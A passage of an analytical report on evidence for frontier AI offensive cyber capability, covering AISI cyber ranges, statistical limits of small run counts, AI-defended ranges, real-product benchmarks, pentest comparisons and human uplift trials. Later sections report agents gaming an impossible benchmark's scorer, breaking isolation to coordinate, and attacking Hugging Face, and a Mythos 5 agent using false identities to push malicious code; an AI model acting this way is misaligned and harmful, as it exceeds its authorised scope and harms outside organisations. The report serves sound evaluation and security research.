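Headlines mostly cited the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, compares the fastest time with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this doesn't show how AI compares with human attackers, because the people who built the test never tried to pass it.

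The models' methods are as informative as their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A planted route tends to consist of known weaknesses that a model can recognise from its training. If a model can also do original research on a system that follows good practice, its success is less likely to depend on the range resembling a textbook exercise.

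#### What made Zero Energy easier than a real target

A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zorz reports that the error let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. They still had no login, but AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside.

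The 12 out of 12 result is therefore an estimate for only part of the attack. If a model got past the outer machines half the time and always succeeded from there, its success rate from outside would be 50%. Nobody knows how often a model would actually get past the outer machines. But real networks contain mistakes too, and exploiting one that the designers had overlooked takes skill. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold.

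The test also had no security team, which is a more important omission. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage.

AISI had also switched off a group of Windows security features because they worked badly on simulated machines. One of them makes stored credentials harder to steal, so its absence may have made some intermediate steps easier. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, the software lacked updates issued since September 2026. Many real companies are at least two months behind with their updates, so the missing updates make the range easier to attack than a well-run network but perhaps not easier than a typical one.

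The network had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Its small size could have helped or hindered the models. A large company's network has more places for an attacker to get lost, but also more forgotten accounts and unpatched machines, any of which might let the attacker in.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Those safeguards affect who could get the model to break into a hardened network, but not whether the model is capable of it. The median cost of $168 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND's scale gives an amateur attacker, but an amateur can't buy the version that AISI tested. OpenAI limits its more permissive version to approved security users.

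Other limits of the test may cause it to understate the danger. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

#### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats the result as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risk. But KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as saying the result is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its published security standards. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable.

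This reading is sensible because if a model can get through a network that follows good practice, even from a favourable position, it should often get through one that doesn't. The agency doesn't estimate the proportion of networks at risk, and tests on a single simulated company wouldn't be enough to do so.

Detectable attacks can still go undetected. In 2026 a team from the American cybersecurity agency CISA tested two organisations that run critical infrastructure by attacking their networks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the testers gained high-level control of both networks, and that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The attackers were people, and two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate. But assuming that every real network has an alert and effective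 security team would be as unrealistic as using a range without one.

### What ten or twelve runs can establish

Range results usually come from about ten attempts, so the true success rate may be far from the observed one. A 95% confidence interval gives the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate p at which such a perfect record would occur only 2.5% of the time:

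p^12 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.74

The table applies the same exact method to the main results.

| Range and model | Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, early Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
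| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A common approximation gives narrower intervals, such as 31% to 83% for six successes in ten. With either method, ten runs are too few to distinguish a model that succeeds occasionally from one that succeeds half the time. Ten failures in ten are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. A model that an evaluator reports "cannot" finish a range after ten attempts may actually finish it one time in four.

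The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is not convincing by itself. Randomly dividing the nine successes and eleven failures between the two versions of Mythos Preview would produce a split at least this uneven 37% of the time. The case that the newer version is better rests on other evidence, including its results on other benchmarks. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At Zero Energy's median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42 runs would cost roughly $7,000 in model use, so money may not be the main obstacle.

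The choice of which runs to count matters more when there are so few runs. AISI had a good reason to leave out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run, but if it had counted the run as a failure, the lower bound of the interval would have been 62% instead of 72%.

Even a narrow interval would show only how often the same model would get through the same network again. It would not show how the model would do on other networks, because twelve runs on Zero Energy still test only one. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI as crediting the company with designing and building the ranges for AISI's earlier research as well. The ranges may therefore share one company's design habits, and models might do better or worse on networks built by others.

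The series gives no rate of progress either. Getting through Zero Energy is clearly a bigger achievement than getting through The Last Ones, but AISI can't put a number on how much harder it is. The results support the claim that models improved a great deal between April and November 2026, but not that they became, say, five times as capable.

### Ranges with active defenders

A few researchers have begun to add the missing defenders, using AI agents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first ran an attacking agent on several undefended ranges. It retrieved all five flags on one commercial training network in 77 minutes, 52% of the flags on a larger one with 15 machines, and 41% across eight scenarios on an open-source platform. On the most realistic ranges, which a company supplies for government and military exercises, it took control of the whole network in every scenario.

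They then ran some of the same scenarios with a defending agent that tightened security settings, watched for intrusions and responded to them. They tried three arrangements: one agent at a point the attacker had to pass, one on every machine, and one with administrator access to the whole network. In two of the open-source scenarios, one with six machines and the other with thirty, the best arrangement cut the attacker's share of flags from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines taken by 45%.

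*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* summarises these results by saying that defenders reduce attacker success "to 0–55%". *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a later publication by some of the same researchers, describes the same result as a reduction *by* 0–55%, which would mean that defenders sometimes had no effect and never stopped more than about half of the attack. The individual results support the first version, because a fall from 16 machines to none leaves attackers with 0% of their earlier success, and a 45% reduction on the company network leaves them with 55%.

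The range of 0–55% doesn't cover every defender tested. A smaller model matched the larger one on several scenarios, but on the company network it lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model did, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. Detection alone saved no machines there, which is a reason for caution about the NCSC's point that AI attacks would probably be detectable.

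#### The network mattered more than the attacker

*Synthetic APTs* ran 20 experiments on two ranges, a company network and a military one. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in all of them, imitating the habits of five known state-linked hacking groups. The defender, either Opus 4.6 or the smaller model, had 30 minutes to prepare before both sides worked at the same time for about five and a half hours.

The attackers compromised the company network in all ten experiments, taking over between 2 and 12 machines, but failed on the military network in all ten. The outcome on each network was the same regardless of which group the attackers imitated or which defender they faced. An evaluator who tested only one network would therefore have reached a conclusion about whether AI attackers beat AI defenders that depended on the network chosen.

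The attackers' failure on the military network may partly reflect a lack of time. Balassone and colleagues mention that an unopposed attacker had earlier needed about 48 hours in total to take that kind of network, compared with four hours for the company one. They respond that the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That is reasonable, but a run of the same length without a defender would be better evidence. The earlier study set no time limit on its military scenario, so the drop from 16 machines taken to none is stronger evidence that defence helped, although security measures already built into the network were partly responsible.

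Their scoring also slightly favours the defenders, because an attacker who held a single machine and got no further counted as contained. This is fair if the attacker wants the whole network, as a ransomware gang usually does, but a spy who wants one file might need only that machine.

In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the attackers took over the defenders' security management software and used it to control other machines. Such software is useful to an intruder because it can reach every computer it protects. Adding defences to a range can therefore help attackers as well as hinder them, an effect that could not appear on an undefended range.

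#### AI defenders as a substitute for security teams

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay useful as models improve, because the same progress strengthens both sides. This would keep the test from becoming too easy, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If attackers succeed half the time both this year and next year, both sides may have improved greatly or neither may have improved. To measure progress in attack, evaluators would have to keep the defender fixed. Using the same model on both sides also does not guarantee an even contest. When Opus 4.6 defended the company network against another copy of itself, it lost every time.

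The defenders in these experiments also had unusual advantages. They knew from the start that they had to stop an intruder, and they could change settings without asking permission. A hospital's security team can't let an AI agent reset every password at midday, because doctors would lose access to patient records. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, simulated networks that give both sides equal freedom will overstate how well AI currently protects real organisations.

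Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, led both studies. The company also supplies the smaller defending model to customers, so it would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat the studies, though the company did report the model's worst failure.

### Many networks instead of one

*AgentCyberRange*, from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, deals better with the problem of testing on a single network. In its first part, models look for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the second, they start from an entry point and try to spread through eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in total. The networks restrict which machines can reach each other, and they include services with no flaws, so the model has to work out which machines are worth attacking. Software checks that the model's reported actions actually happened.

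The tests also vary in how much information the model receives. At the hardest level, it gets only an address. At easier levels, it is told which web pages have flaws and what kind, or is given a map of the network and a list of known weaknesses. Of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 working inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, performed best.

| Task | Address only | With more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
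| Exploiting flaws in web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

Hints doubled the success rate on web applications, so finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty. But even with hints, the system failed two thirds of those tasks, which means exploiting a known flaw was often too hard as well. Most isolated tasks include such hints, so their scores tend to overstate what a model can do without them.

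Some of the eight networks include protective software and honeypots, which are decoy machines used only to expose intruders. The models sometimes got past the software, but they also accessed honeypots and left signs that could alert defenders. This supports the NCSC's view that such attacks are detectable, at least when carried out by models of that generation.

The scores count only 110 flaws, so they leave out real flaws that the models found and the researchers hadn't known about, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. The figures are from GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts. The later Astra models would probably do much better, so the comparison between columns is likely to stay useful for longer than the percentages.

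Anyone can download AgentCyberRange and repeat the tests, which isn't true of AISI's ranges. But making it public risks contamination, as with public puzzles.

### How far success carries over to defended targets

The third linking assumption is that success in a test carries over to real, defended targets. Separate experiments on ranges have now tested parts of it. GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened network where nobody was responding to the attack. The attackers that faced active defenders used Claude Opus 4.6, which on average completed only half the steps on The Last Ones. None of these experiments tested a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra against active defenders, and none used a human security team.

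Combining the two sets of results to fill the gap would be a mistake. Defenders left attackers with at most 55% of their success elsewhere, but reducing Zero Energy's 12 out of 12 to 55% on that basis would assume that a defender who holds back Opus 4.6 would hold back GPT-6.2 Astra equally well. It would also treat the share of machines taken on one network as the probability of reaching the goal on another.

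The assumption is best supported for small, poorly protected networks that nobody monitors, since the ranges closely resemble them. For a hardened network without an effective security team, Zero Energy provides good evidence about an attacker who is already inside, but much less about one who still has to break in. For a large organisation with cloud services and people who respond to alerts, the ranges show that models have many of the necessary skills, but not how often an attack would succeed.

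Time may matter most against human defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a security team that took a day to investigate its first alert would have been too late in at least half the runs. A team that disconnected the right machine within an hour could have stopped even the fastest run, if the model had set off an alert by then. In April, AISI said it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Running the same model on the same network with and without a human team would show how often the defenders notice in time and what the model does once they start to respond.

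## Evidence from real software and live systems

The builders of a cyber range know what is on it and have usually left a way in. Nobody has that knowledge of a current phone, a database used by thousands of companies, or a university's working network. Tests on such systems come closer to what attackers face, but success means finding a weakness that nobody planted, and failure may mean only that there was none to find.

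A model that breaks into the current version of a database may have discovered a flaw that the developers and every earlier researcher missed, and the same method may work against anyone who runs that version. Once the developers publish a fix, the next model can look up the answer, so the flaw no longer tests whether a model can discover it independently.

Failure is harder to interpret. When a model fails a capture-the-flag puzzle, the evaluator can compare its work with the solution. A real product has no known solution to compare against, and it may have no exploitable flaw. Suppose a model breaks into 40 of 100 products. If all 100 had a flaw that a skilled attacker could have exploited, the model missed 60, but if only 50 did, it missed ten. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as proof of a minimum level of capability, and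 warns that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

### Real products as test targets

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built on phones, databases, browsers and other real products, which keep their normal protections where the set-up allows. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It fixes the goal and the model's starting position, tools and budget, so different models face the same problem even if they approach it differently. In one challenge, the model controls an ordinary phone app with no special permissions and has to copy a file from the phone's downloads folder.

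Each challenge hides a flag that the model can read only by achieving the goal. Irregular also leaves markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the flag. Irregular credits this partial progress separately from solutions.

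Nobody knows the solutions in advance, so Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be, grading it Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. It bases the grade on factors such as how closely researchers have already examined the software and how strong its protections are. The table shows the share of challenges that two OpenAI models solved in Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
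|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, most likely because the grades are rough guesses. Software that experts have studied for years can still contain a careless mistake from last month's update, and software that looks easy may have no flaw an attacker can use. The grades are still somewhat informative, since Astra solved Easy challenges about twice as often as Medium ones. But both models did slightly better on Hard than on Medium, so the difference between those two grades may not mean much.

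Another possibility is that Astra has something Sol lacked that challenges of every grade require, such as persistence in searching. That would explain why Astra's gain was largest where flaws are easiest to find. Chance may also have played a part, but readers can't judge how much because Irregular doesn't give the number of challenges in each grade.

Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. The two models are equal by that definition, because both solved some Hard challenges and neither solved an Elite one. The totals of 34 and 86 are a better measure of the improvement because they don't depend on the difficulty grades.

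Sol's failure to solve any Elite challenges is limited evidence that it can't, because the set included at most about 30 of them. Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges, and no more than about 17% in any grade, so roughly 200 must have been below Elite. A model that can solve one in ten Elite challenges could still fail all 30. Some of them may also be impossible to solve.

Even the totals mix two skills, exploiting known flaws and discovering new ones. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a publicly known flaw, so they test only the first skill, and the published scores don't separate these from the rest. But Astra did find several zero-days, including one in a widely used database that let it run its own code on the server. It also found one on an up-to-date phone that let an app change or delete text messages it was only allowed to read.

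A third zero-day was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox. Against an ordinary user's browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's at the same assumed price per token. But an attacker also pays for failed runs, so Astra's cost per success isn't necessarily lower.

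### Scenarios drawn from real incidents

FrontierCyber uses real products but does not yet put models under pressure to avoid detection, which Irregular lists as a possible extension. Irregular's other main test, CyScenarioBench, includes some of that pressure but runs on simulated networks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company's staff take a real incident, identify the attacker's decisions and what each one depended on, and build a new network with the same structure. Monitoring tools on the network respond to the attacker. Simulated employees differ in how easily they can be deceived, and in some scenarios the model must find a password in a recording of a meeting. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

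The 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol mentioned earlier are average success rates over these complete scenarios. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. Irregular says a simulation can't fully reproduce the complexity, defences and human behaviour of a working organisation, and ten scenarios cover only a few of the ways organisations differ.

In Irregular's assessment, Astra succeeded 52% of the time on short tasks that test evasion, or avoiding detection, and Sol succeeded 51% of the time. Astra had become much better at breaking into systems but not noticeably better at staying hidden, which may be the assessment's most important result for monitored networks.

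### AISI's search of its own platform

Authorised tests on an organisation's own systems show what happens when real monitoring is running. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to attack a separate copy of its research platform. The copy contained no real data but had the same alarms and weaknesses as the live platform. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

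One model found a way to do this by combining five separate steps, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding staff time.

The simplest method was to have a coding agent read the platform's source code and report weaknesses, and the larger problem with it was staff time. It produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than labelled or could not be exploited. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that other code already prevented. Only experienced engineers could sort the warnings, so this method took the most human time overall, although it was the easiest to start. The other two methods, in which the model tried to break in, gave more conclusive results.

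False alarms therefore affect defenders and attackers differently. A defender has to investigate every serious warning, while an attacker can have the model try each lead and drop those that fail. The attacker's main risk is being detected during one of these attempts.

In this exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The NCSC expects AI attacks on company networks to be detectable, but on this evidence that depends on which monitoring a company has bought and whether anyone acts on the alerts.

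AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed or what share of the warnings were false, so we can't calculate a success rate. The exercise also began with an insider's access. It is good evidence that models can find serious, unplanned weaknesses in a professionally run system, but it can't show how often an outsider would get in.

### AI agents beside professional testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten of these professionals and several AI agents on the same live network, which belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. Each human tester had up to ten hours and an account with a student's permissions.

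The researchers also built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs a changing team of other models and a separate component checks findings before submission. They ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and scored the first ten hours of each run. They gave each valid finding points for its technical difficulty and the damage it could do.

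| Tester | Place out of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings, while the agents submitted many, sometimes for simple reasons. For example, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

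According to the study's abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. At these rates, ten hours of work cost about $30 per valid finding for the seventh-placed version, $66 for the second-placed version and $87 for the average professional. Both versions were therefore cheaper per finding than the average professional, but by less than the hourly rates in the abstract suggest, and these figures leave out the time people spent rejecting false findings.

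The comparison between scaffolds matters more for judging risk. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored nearly three times as much with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. One reason is that CyAgent stopped in under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept working. The puzzles were too short for this to matter, so an evaluator who relied on them would have concluded that the scaffold made little difference.

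The researchers also looked at four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. When they gave the GPT-5 version hints, it found each one at least once. Its main difficulty was recognising where to look, rather than carrying out the attack. In *AgentCyberRange*, hints similarly doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications.

Agents and people also missed different things. ARTEMIS struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, so it missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found. But it didn't need a web browser, and it broke into an old server that none of the professionals could break into because their browsers refused to load the server's pages. An organisation that has passed a test by human professionals may therefore still have weaknesses that an AI agent would find.

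The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the results overstate what the testers could have done against active defenders. On the other hand, the testers had only ten hours for work that usually takes one to two weeks, and the models are now more than a year old. The exact ranking is unreliable because each version of ARTEMIS ran only once and the researchers say their sample was too small for statistical tests. The study still shows that agents could find serious weaknesses on a large working network in 2025.

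### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents being tested attacked real organisations that had not agreed to take part. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the largest case with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the case began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. The benchmark's developers had not realised this, so even when a benchmark uses known flaws, its developers may not know which tasks can be solved.

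Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for information about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents found a weakness in how the company's servers handled uploaded data and used it to get further into its systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

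Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. The company detected the intrusion largely with AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) adds that when the company asked leading AI models to help analyse the attack, safeguards meant to slow attackers also blocked some of this defensive work, and the company had to use another model, GLM.

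In this incident, unlike in the simulated networks, a capable AI attacker faced a real company's defenders. The defenders stopped it, but only about two days after the agents began running their own code on the company's servers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the hardened Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, so two days could be enough for an attacker with a clear goal to finish.

### AISI's own incident

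AISI had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on cyber ranges with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the 19 actions are not independent incidents.

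In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by using false identities to pressure one of its volunteer maintainers, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

These incidents concern propensity, or what a model tends to do, as well as capability. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes two researchers who differ on what to emphasise. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have taken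 routes nobody authorised, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent this.

AISI's follow-up experiments support parts of both views. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, which fits Mitchell's point about the set-up. But its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

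For estimates of deliberate misuse, whether the attack worked matters more than why the model attempted it, because a criminal would supply the goal and need only the model's capability. The incidents are more directly relevant to another scenario, in which an agent doing authorised work causes a break-in that nobody wanted.

### Whether success carries over to real targets

Talos, Cisco's security research arm, comes close to treating the Hugging Face case as proof of the third linking assumption, that success in tests carries over to real targets. It argues that the capabilities now exist and that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent".

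That goes too far, because the main model in the attack was an unreleased internal OpenAI model, the safeguards were deliberately relaxed, and OpenAI was paying for the computing. Few criminals have any of these advantages, so the fourth assumption, that attackers can get the capability, would still have to hold. But malicious intent could also make such an attack more effective, since these agents spent much of their time tricking a scorer, and a criminal group would have aimed them at something valuable from the start.

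The incident shows that AI agents can get into at least one real company that was defending itself. How they got in also fits the other evidence. An exposed credential helped the agents at Hugging Face, though they also discovered new weaknesses and combined them. AISI's platform was misconfigured, and several professionals in the university trial got in through outdated servers and default or weak passwords. Success on real targets has not depended on defeating the strongest protections, which is consistent with Irregular's finding of no success against fully hardened targets.

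This makes the third assumption stronger for ordinary organisations than for exceptional ones. But exceptional organisations are still at risk, because even a technically sophisticated company can accidentally leave a credential exposed, and an agent that can search thousands of machines equally thoroughly is well suited to finding it.

These incidents can't tell us how likely an attack is to succeed, because they aren't a representative sample. They became known because agents got in or somebody noticed them trying. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) links AISI's incident to Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had breached three companies during tests. The success rate would be 100% if the agents had tried only those three companies and 1% if they had tried 300, but the news reports could look much the same in either case.

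AISI found that agents went beyond their task in ten of 122 runs, but this is not the rate at which their attacks worked. Wijk and colleagues had more than 1,000 transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, and did not investigate whether those agents attacked other targets. To estimate a success rate, investigators would need a list of every organisation the agents tried to break into, including those that never noticed the attempt.

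Evaluators could collect such lists in future tests, but those tests will be more restricted. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it is resuming most of its evaluation work with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The internet limits protect outsiders but remove tools that a real attacker would have, so future scores may understate what a model could do with open internet access.

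## Evidence from people using AI to attack

In most of the tests described so far, the model works alone, but real attackers are people. Controlled trials measure uplift directly by having volunteers attempt the same hacking tasks with and without AI. Records of real attacks cover criminals and spies, but nobody knows how those attackers would have done without AI.

### Controlled trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to AI affects people's performance, using a randomised controlled trial or a similar method. They write that such studies increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing advanced models. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ in skill from people who don't.

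Meta ran an early study of this kind on its Llama 3 405B model, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices who did technical work in other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack with ordinary search engines, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chatbot. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in completion was statistically significant, so either could be due to ordinary variation between volunteers. No novice finished a whole attack in either hour.

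Everyone used the model in the second hour, so some of the novices' gain may have come from practice rather than the model. But some volunteers lost time in that hour because they were late for meetings or waited for the model to finish long answers, which would have hidden part of any real benefit. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that the study could detect only large effects. Their results are decent evidence that a 2024 chatbot didn't greatly improve anyone's hacking within an hour, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

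RAND later ran a larger, randomised trial for AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The AI group used leading chatbots of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among more technical people. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

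A finding of no statistically significant uplift doesn't mean that AI gave no uplift, especially when the groups are small. Suppose 48% of 40 novices with AI finished a task, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The 18-point gain would not be statistically significant, because its 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +39 points. The result would be consistent with anything from AI slightly lowering the success rate to more than doubling it.

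Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. If they are right, chatbots may increase the number of attackers more than the skill of each one. Safeguards reduced the benefit. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

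### From chatbots to agents

RAND's trial was out of date before it was published in May 2026. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process froze. They did not repeat the trial with novices, so the follow-up doesn't show how well real beginners would do with these models.

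*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), an Austrian case study, followed a beginner as she used an AI agent to attempt five puzzles from a national competition. She was a computer science student and one of the study's two researchers. She solved four puzzles and gave up on the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours. The comparison group was 29 people who had tried the competition and answered a survey, but only four of them reported results for the hardest puzzle.

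The student had never hacked before, but she had about six years of vocational experience with computer systems and had practised on easier puzzles with the agent. Nobody knows how many of the five puzzles she would have solved without it, so the study can't measure uplift. It is more useful for describing how the agent helped. The agent suggested where to start and broke problems into steps, and she tried more approaches than most of the people surveyed. On one puzzle the agent couldn't use a standard tool properly, so she did a calculation by hand and took seven hours, compared with an average of under two for the others.

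The clearest evidence of uplift comes from a Chinese trial in which people worked with an agent. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people with similar penetration-testing experience. They randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and barred the other from using any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, and security experts scored the weaknesses each participant found according to severity.

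| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found weaknesses in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Getting into the internal network is probably the most important result for judging danger, because companies keep most of what a thief wants there. The share of people who got in was 50 percentage points higher with AI, with a 95% interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if we ignore the pairing. But the best score went to someone without AI, and the unaided group made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them rated High or Critical.

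Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once by itself. It scored 76, higher than the average for people using AI, but never got into the internal network. They conclude that people and AI together achieve something neither easily achieves alone, but one run is too little evidence for that. Even if the agent alone could get in 65% of the time, as often as the people using it, a single run would have a 35% chance of failing. The logs provide better support, because the 20 participants intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next.

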